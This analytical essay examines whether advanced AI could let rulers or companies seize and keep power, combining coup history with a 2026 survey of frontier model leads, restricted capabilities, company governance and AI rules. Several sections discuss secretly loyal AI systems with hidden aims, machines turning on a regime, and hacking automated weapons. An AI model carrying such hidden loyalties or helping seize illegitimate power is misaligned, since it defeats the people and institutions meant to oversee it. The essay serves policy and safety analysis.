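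The argument starts with Hariri and Wingender's finding, from cross-country data since the early nineteenth century, that advanced arms protected autocrats from uprisings but not from military coups. Adam Casey's *Up in Arms* adds that dictators with American backing in the Cold War lasted no longer than those without outside help, and that the aid often destabilised them. Arming a ruler also arms the officers who could stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues think AI could protect rulers from coups too, because weapons that operate themselves have no officers to join a plot. Rulers would gain a great deal from this, since insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's records of how autocrats fell.

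### How many people a ruler needs

History supports the first premise, but rulers have needed many people to cooperate and only a few to be loyal. *How Tyrants Fall* suggests that losing even dozens of key military figures would endanger Kim Jong-un's rule, and that Xi Jinping needs the loyalty of the Communist Party's elite rather than that of a billion citizens.

Better weapons have long been reducing the number of guards a ruler needs. Wingender told Scientia that cheaper and more effective arms let modern autocrats manage with "fewer loyal men". But a ruler with any guards still faces the guard problem, so this trend is weak evidence about a ruler with none.

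Dependence on soldiers has also protected the public less reliably than the argument implies. Davidson and colleagues call people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. But the palace guards of Rome and Istanbul mostly removed rulers to protect their own pay and position, and in 1989 the Chinese government found soldiers who would shoot their way into Beijing. An obedient machine army would make almost any ruler harder to remove, and it would eliminate the rarer cases in which soldiers refuse to attack a crowd, as they did in Manila in 1986.

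The argument assumes that rulers have depended on workers as well as soldiers. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Davidson said on AXRP that one military government in Ghana gave up power because discontent was widespread and the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation. A government with enough machines capable of doing those people's work might not have to give up power.

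### Replacing soldiers, officials and workers

No ruler has governed with machines in place of people, so no historical case tests the second premise directly. The closest evidence concerns the specialists that complicated weapons still need, such as the Afghan air force's foreign contractors and the firing team at the French nuclear test site. Automation might therefore move the guard problem from soldiers to the machines' engineers, suppliers and operators, who would be harder to replace than soldiers.

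The political scientist James Fearon raises a related objection in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if an AI system designed a brilliant swarm of drones, somebody would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to make thousands of further decisions before it could use the drones in a war. The people who make those decisions want different things and know things they do not share.

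Davidson and colleagues expect AI to do this work too. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If robots can build and repair other robots, a ruler can dismiss the engineers as well as the soldiers. But this reply holds only if automation is almost complete, because a ruler still faces the guard problem if even one technician can redirect the machines. During the transition, a few specialists could block a coup or carry one out themselves.

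That transition could be long. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and argued that safety-critical fields adopt inventions only after long delays. Armies are often slow buyers too, with established suppliers and officers who distrust new equipment.

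Hadshar accepts in an interview with 80,000 Hours that military procurement can be very slow, but this makes her more worried, because an army that has bought little AI will have little practice in vetting it, and a war scare could then force it to buy a great deal at once. She cites the Manhattan Project, which took four or five years, as an example of how fast governments can move when they see an urgent need. The data on how weapons spread support her only modestly. War or a neighbour's purchase brought adoption forward by only a few years, which matters less if the usual delay is decades.

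A coup might not require a fully automated army. *AI-enabled coups* points out that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Ghana's 1981 coup fits this pattern, but the soldiers who stood aside there could expect to keep serving whoever won. Human soldiers who watched machines seize the capital might expect the new ruler to dismiss them, a fear that led the Janissaries to revolt. A small automated force could therefore meet more determined resistance than a small human one.

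A small coup force would meet less resistance if the rest of the army were automated too. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that 10 per cent of the machines could be enough if the other 90 per cent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Building them this way would recreate the hesitation that has let small coups succeed, even though inaction may seem safe for a machine that cannot tell which side is legitimate.

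### Loyalty by design

Rulers have tried to create loyal soldiers before, but Egypt's mamluks, who were slave soldiers, murdered the heir of the sultan who had bought them. An AI system could differ because its makers would shape its aims directly instead of relying on gratitude.

Such loyalty would not necessarily have to be secret. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival grows. Its officials train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. Davidson told AXRP that it might be legal under current American law to program robot soldiers to follow the president's instructions, although he thinks this would go against the constitution's intention. The military AI systems of 2025 simply followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. That arrangement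 protects the public only as long as human operators are still involved and able to refuse orders.

Secret loyalty would work more like espionage. A system would appear to serve the army or the government while it advanced somebody else's interests. History shows that people near power, such as palace guards, can hide their disloyalty. But human plotters have to recruit one another, and each recruit might betray them. A hidden aim in one widely used AI system could reach every copy without any recruiting, which has no historical precedent. That aim might be hard to detect if only the company that built the system was advanced enough to inspect it, which is why Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to have deep access. They also say that the deception that researchers had produced by 2025 was basic and easy to discover.

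*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that a regime cannot rely on machine loyalty. Strong states, it says, depend on virtues such as honour and sacrifice, which a machine can only simulate, and a government has no way to punish a machine that disobeys. On this view, autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure.

A ruler needs machines to obey, though, not to be sincere. The worry about control is more serious, and Davidson partly shares it. He agrees that a president who knew his AI was unreliable would be unwise to give it an army. But a president who wrongly trusted it might still take power with its help and later lose it to the machines. Unreliable AI protects the public from a coup only if the would-be ruler knows it is unreliable.

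AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders. *AI-enabled coups* recommends training them to do so, and tentatively suggests an absolute ban on autonomous weapons firing at a country's own citizens. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI would allow the same kind of disobedience.

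A machine's refusal could be more effective than a soldier's. The Chinese government could work around General Xu's refusal in 1989 because other soldiers were willing to obey. Copies of one AI model would probably all respond to an order in the same way, so a ruler might have no other unit that would obey. But a flaw in the model's judgement would also affect the whole force.

It is hard to write a rule for which orders a machine army should obey. In a constitutional crisis each side says that the law supports it, and an army that deferred to a court on every question would let the judges seize power. Davidson and colleagues admit that they have no complete answer, and that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while taking power. A general who refuses an order can at least tell other people, whereas a leader might be able to retrain a machine before anyone outside learns that it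 refused.

### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. The history of conquest and of the atomic bomb suggests that this access would be hard to keep exclusive. Prussia had its breech-loading rifle largely to itself for about twenty years, and the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years.

Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. If commercial companies lead its development and armies can adapt their products, military AI should spread quickly and the first army to adopt it should gain little. He allowed that applications from secret military research are harder to copy, and that the cost of computing could exclude all but the richest companies and states. He was writing in 2018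 about AI built for particular tasks, so his argument does not settle what would happen with systems that can do almost any job. Kapoor and colleagues, who take much stronger systems seriously, also expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

Davidson and colleagues reply that the public may never get the capabilities that matter most for a coup. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they have good safety reasons not to release a system that excels at hacking or weapons research. If AI speeds up AI research, a few months' head start could become a very large lead in capability. Fewer people inside a company could also have access to these systems once AI replaces the researchers who now need them for their work.

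Whether a lead of months is enough depends on how quickly its holder can turn it into force. The United States gained a monopoly on atomic weapons in 1945 but had few usable bombs for several years. Someone who had to build factories and robots would face similar delays. Hacking could be faster, because a successful attacker can take over weapons that already exist, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out. A short lead is therefore much more dangerous where an army has already automated than where soldiers still hold the weapons.

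Davidson said on AXRP that he knew of no arms company that had used its weapons to take power, which suggests that making superior weapons is not enough. He gave two reasons. The weapons needed soldiers, who were loyal to the state, and a country usually had several suppliers, who would all have had to join the plot. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company could remove the need for other suppliers to take part. Davidson concedes that there is little precedent for companies seizing power, though he mentions an American fruit company that arranged a coup in a poor country. The East India Company is a stronger precedent because it governed much of India with its own army, but even that army mutinied in 1857.

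### Rivals who could stop it

Other people with powerful AI could resist a takeover. Fearon thinks nuclear weapons will continue to prevent states from conquering each other. An attacker would have to disable the defender's whole arsenal at the first attempt, using a plan it had never tested under real conditions, and the defender could keep changing its methods. He concludes that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

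This is a good objection to the fear that one AI-enabled regime would rule the world, but it is little comfort to the people living under such a regime. If the coup happened in a country with nuclear weapons, those weapons would protect the new ruler from foreign armies.

Within a country, *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Erica De Bruin's research on coups suggests that this form of counterbalancing would make a takeover less likely to succeed but could turn a failed one into a civil war, as in Sudan. Rival machines might also lack the reluctance that human soldiers often feel about firing on their own army. Several suppliers are still safer than one, because a single supplier's flaw or hidden loyalty could affect every weapon at once.

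### How long such a regime could last

The last premise goes furthest beyond the record. Regime insiders, uprisings and public pressure for democracy account for 267 of the 303 removals in Svolik's data, but a ruler who was safe from all three could still be removed by assassins or foreign powers. Suppose a dictator has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing office in any of these ways. Removing the first three dangers and leaving the others unchanged would cut that to about 0.6 per cent. Leaving aside natural death, the dictator would then have an even chance of lasting about 115 years, instead of 14.

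That is a very long time, but not indefinite. At a yearly risk of 0.6 per cent, the regime's chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 400. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have to be below 0.07 per cent, so the regime would have to remove nearly all of the remaining danger too.

Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours explains how a regime with advanced AI might last indefinitely. AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death, which would end the succession problem that destroyed so many earlier rulers' arrangements. If one country came to dominate all the others, no foreign power would be left to overthrow its regime. Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence counts directly against such dominance, so the claim that a regime could last indefinitely is much weaker than the claim that it could be hard to remove.

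A ruling group of several people would also have to stay united, with no independent court to settle its disputes. Machines loyal to the group would need instructions for what to do when its members disagreed, and whoever wrote those instructions could become the real ruler. A sole commander would avoid this problem. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a successful plotter could later replace even close allies with AI, and allies who expected that would have a strong reason not to help.

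The machines themselves might also turn on the regime. There is no historical record from which to estimate that risk, but even a 1 per cent risk each year would leave the regime with less than a 40 per cent chance of lasting a century.

### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks that power could also become extremely concentrated without anyone seizing it. She still worries about military coups, but she puts more weight than Davidson does on wealth and on people's ability to understand what is happening. In the scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, the United States still holds elections. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment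 and shape what everyone else reads.

All this happens because people lose the ability to withhold their labour. A government can lock up a worker but cannot easily take over the worker's skills, so workers have some leverage even under a harsh regime. If machines do all valuable work, a general strike does not hurt the government. Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth, but she points out that people who live on benefits depend on the goodwill of whoever pays them.

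Her main historical comparison is the "resource curse", the tendency of states that depend on oil or mineral revenue to neglect their citizens. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived. But 30 per cent may also be too small a share to undermine democracy, in which case strong institutions might not protect a country whose revenue came almost entirely from AI.

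The "coercive imbalance" that The Journal of Politics Blog describes outside Western Europe is similar, because rulers with modern arms could hold power while offering the population little in return.

Other history suggests that rights can outlast the need that helped to create them. Young American men kept the vote after the draft ended, and democracies let retired and unemployed people vote. These examples are only mildly reassuring, because neither comes from a country where hardly anyone's work was needed. When an interviewer suggested to Hadshar that rights might last in this way, she agreed that values matter as well as economics. But she did not want to rely on values, partly because most people do not live in democracies and partly because AI could change what people believe. She also says the outcome she fears would be much more extreme than anything in the past.

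A gradual loss of power would be hard to resist because people would have no shared signal to act. The coup records show that soldiers and protesters act when they expect others to act with them, and an event such as a stolen election or a broadcast from a captured radio station creates that expectation. Hadshar's scenario contains no such event. If a regime consists of the rules that really decide who governs, her scenario is a regime change with no identifiable date.

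### The case for concentrating control

Some people worry instead that too many people might control powerful AI. Fearon regards the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups as a more likely danger than conquest by an AI-enabled state. If AI made such weapons cheap and defences against them failed, the safest policy might be for one authority to keep the most dangerous systems to itself. The 80,000 Hours article adds that a sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, and that great-power war would end if one country held all the power. The Baruch Plan and Bertrand Russell's proposals rested on similar reasoning about the atomic bomb.

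Restricting a dangerous AI system to a few holders could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each holder has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. With 10,000 holders, the yearly risk is about 63 per cent. With ten it is about 0.1 per cent, and with one it is 0.01 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction comes from cutting thousands of holders to ten, and going from ten to one gives somebody a monopoly. If the catastrophe could kill everyone, though, even 0.1 per cent a year is a high risk to accept.

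Davidson and colleagues recommend something close to the middle option for military capabilities, with several government bodies overseeing them and none in sole control. They would give hacking tools first to the people who defend important systems. They would widely share AI that gives strategic advice, because withholding it from the public adds little safety and could give one faction a large advantage. They accept that a single national AI project might improve security and reduce racing, but would avoid one unless other risks made it necessary.

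Davidson also ranked AI-enabled coups above AI-enabled terrorism on AXRP, though he said he had not studied the comparison in depth. He argued that very few people want to kill everyone and nearly all powerful people have reason to help stop them, while many people want more power and some of them will already control advanced AI. This is a reasonable argument about motives, but one terrorist might be enough to kill everyone, so it cannot settle the question without an estimate of how well defences would work.

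Trying to concentrate control could be dangerous. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and companies might take greater risks if they thought the winner would hold power permanently. Restrictions may also fail to keep capable models scarce, which is one reason Kapoor and colleagues put more emphasis on making society resilient to misuse.

The American atomic monopoly is the closest precedent for leaving the most dangerous technology with one government, and American voters kept their power throughout it. But atomic bombs were useless for controlling voters. A government with the only advanced AI could use the same systems to guard against terrorists, police its own streets and replace the officials who might object.

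## Who controls advanced AI in 2026

No government or company has a monopoly on advanced AI. At the start of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offered models of nearly equal ability, and anyone with enough hardware could download and run Chinese models that were some months behind. But developers keep some of their strongest capabilities from the public, and at several of these companies a few people have the final say.

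### Leads of weeks and months

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 62. Google's best model had 61, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

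The lead changed several times during the year. OpenAI was narrowly ahead in January, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, and Anthropic took first place in February. By June Anthropic was about five points ahead of its nearest rival, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Google led in the autumn until Fable 5.2 passed it.

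Three points is a small lead. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows that OpenAI's best model gained five points between its September and November versions. At that pace, three points amount to five or six weeks of progress, though a point may not mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The lead also depends on running Fable 5.2 with no limit on the computing it uses for each answer. One setting lower, it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On a different test, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts Astra first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity.

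Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are further behind. The research group Epoch AI found that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The engineer Sebastian Raschka, whose figures run to 3 December, puts the usual lag at two to six months. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that, by his measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. *How far behind are open models* estimates the gap at eight to ten months on private tests, which developers cannot see in advance, and four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public tests.

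Hacking is probably the ability that matters most for a quick seizure of power. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models' lag in hacking at six to seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for a model released in June, down from six to ten for earlier ones. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives the developer's own results, in which the Kimi model beats the September version of Astra by 65.7 to 58.2 on one test of computer work but scores less than half as much as Astra on one test of attacking software.

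It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI saw it narrow, but Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. The United States has tightened rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers have made it harder to train new models on their models' answers.

These models also spread less widely than "anyone can download it" suggests. The Kimi model is about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 compressed, which is far too large for a home computer. Companies, universities and governments can run it, but most individuals must rent it from someone who does.

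All these lags start on the day a company releases a model. Its staff use models before they are released, so the developers' real lead over the public is longer by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

### Restricted models and secret findings

Developers now hold back some capabilities. In September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI later limited a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

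Anthropic sells two versions of the same base model, the exclusive Claude Mythos 5 and the public Claude Fable 5. Fable has filters that pass questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expected the filters to affect fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The filters separate public from exclusive access, and Anthropic can remove them for anyone it chooses.

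Restricting access to strong AI models can reduce misuse because a software flaw is most dangerous between its discovery and its repair. Epoch AI showed how little skill it takes to exploit that interval by giving an open-weight model fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. If defenders get a strong model first, they can find and repair flaws before criminals have a tool that finds them.

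During the same weeks or months, though, the developer and its chosen customers know ways into other people's computers that nobody else does. They may use this knowledge only for repairs, but the public has to take their word for it. Clem Delangue, who runs the open-model platform Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders everywhere, since a system that stops one attack can stop millions. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That seems right about hospitals, but it supports delaying release until they catch up, not restricting it permanently.

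The most striking case concerns encryption. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a widely used cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. In December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected methods, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish how they had made them.

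Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the US government about the weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, and consulted it about what to disclose. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend this research, but they appear to be continuing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) argues that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

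That describes the position in early December fairly well, but it may not last. Two companies reached such findings independently, so a third could too. The advantage also shrinks as people switch to newer encryption without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. Many governments, banks and armies will take longer, and anyone who has stored old encrypted messages may still be able to read them later. If the attacks prove practical, whoever holds them will have an unusual power to spy on rivals, perhaps for several years.

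### Who can direct the companies

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows how voting power is divided. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, intended to have five independent trustees, elects and can remove a majority of the board. Seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore outvote all other shareholders.

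Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that investors might push it to put profit before safety. The arrangement prevents that and gives no single founder control, but it leaves the trust as the main body that could restrain the founders. Fortune reported that the trust's power has no end date but that the company can amend it, so its strength depends on who must approve amendments. The company's process for choosing directors will also be less independent than most. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

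Other developers have fewer people in control. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, concentrated power in Musk when it sold shares to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of the votes in its parent company between them. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the business.

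The right to vote on directors falls well short of control over a model. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The episode is reassuring in that it shows a handful of directors could not run the company against its workforce. It is less reassuring that the workforce used its power to keep a leader whom the board had tried to hold to account.

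Share structures also do not show who could copy a model, remove its filters or train a hidden loyalty into it. That depends on who has which passwords, what is logged and who reviews whose work, and companies publish much less about these things than about their share structures.

### Soldiers, targets and a dispute with the Pentagon

Some weapons already fire without a person deciding each shot. For decades, naval guns have fired automatically at incoming missiles because a person would be too slow. In Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between pilots and drones, software can steer a drone the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked. But no country is known to have machines that could hold a city without soldiers.

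AI has gone further in choosing targets. A 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described an American army corps that used an AI system called Maven in exercises. The corps estimated that about 20 people using Maven could match the best targeting unit of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The 20 still approved the targets, but a commander who wanted an unlawful strike would have far fewer people to persuade.

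Human approval can also become a formality. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that they had often spent about 20 seconds checking a person an AI system had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military answered that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, fewer people are really making decisions than the size of the chain of command suggests.

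American policy allows more automation. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The department can also revise its own directive.

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to set firmer limits by refusing to loosen its safeguards for military use and drawing "red lines" at mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *Deepfake scams target Indian global executives* mentions in passing. After the company refused to change its contract, the government tried to declare it a supply-chain risk, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Officials normally use that label for suppliers that a foreign enemy might subvert. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful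 retaliation, according to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Defence officials made a serious argument that elected governments and the law, not contractors, should decide how an army fights. A company with a veto over military operations is itself an unelected power. But a supplier's refusal is one of the few things that could replace a soldier's refusal once machines do soldiers' work.

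This refusal was a weak check on the government, however. Within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said kept similar limits. The government could turn to another supplier, much as the Chinese leadership found other soldiers in 1989. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one company to seize power, but it also helps a government bypass a company that objects.

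### Rules against seizures of power

Developers have written rules for their models about illegitimate power. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain such power. It suggests that Claude consider whether the person seeking power is using a fair process, is acting openly, and can still be held to account by courts, elections or the press. One of its few absolute rules forbids helping anyone seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised model for an army or for the company's own research could follow different rules.

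OpenAI's equivalent of Claude's constitution is its Model Spec. The 2025 version rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance, undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic life. It says less than the constitution about how a model should recognise an attempted coup.

Governments have so far concentrated on accidents and misuse. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Donald Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could help uncover a hidden loyalty if those standards let them examine how a company trains its models and who can change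 them.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California's law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, and does not mention a seizure of power. Its whistleblower protection may still be the most useful of these measures against a plot inside a company, because plotters need their colleagues to keep quiet.

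| Measure | Whom it binds | Could those it restrains remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic's general-access models | Yes. Anthropic could rewrite it, or train a model without it |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models | Yes. OpenAI could rewrite it |
| White House accord | The companies that signed it | Yes. It is voluntary, and it does not restrain the president |
| State laws | Large AI developers | Not by themselves, but Congress could override the states |

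None of these measures binds a head of government, the person most likely to have both an army and access to the best AI. Older law, including the constitution, does bind heads of government through the courts, but it works partly because officials and soldiers refuse illegal orders.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Congress would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation for their own benefit.

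Sacks's charge has some force, because Amodei runs one of the companies that would be subject to the rules, and large companies can afford assessments and lawyers more easily than new rivals can. But the waiting period does not fit the charge well. A wait of 60 to 90 days is longer than Anthropic's apparent lead over OpenAI and would use up much of its lead over open-weight models. If only the leading companies had to wait, the developers behind them would catch up.

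The power to block training would let officials stop a company from building something dangerous, perhaps including a secretly loyal model. But a president could also threaten to use it against a company that refused military work, much as the government used the supply-chain label against Anthropic. The risk of such abuse would depend largely on whether an independent body held the power and how quickly a court could review decisions to use it.

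### What a plotter would still need

AI developers' leads in 2026 are far shorter than the American atomic monopoly or Prussia's lead in rifles. Suppose the head of a leading developer wanted to take power using the company's best unreleased model. That model might be several months ahead of anything the public could use, but its lead over the internal models of two or three rival companies would probably be much shorter, and those rivals would have strong reason to raise the alarm. Such a lead might be long enough for hacking, but not for building an army of robots.

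The executive would also need help from many people. Engineers would have to run the model and keep quiet about it. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from other companies, whose staff could cut them off. Soldiers would have to obey the new ruler or at least not resist.

A president would already have an army and would need only one willing supplier. Officers, technicians, operators and the supplier's staff could still refuse. Nobody has a good estimate of how many refusals would stop such an attempt. In the American targeting exercises, though, the number of people needed fell by about 99 per cent with AI systems much weaker than those of 2026.
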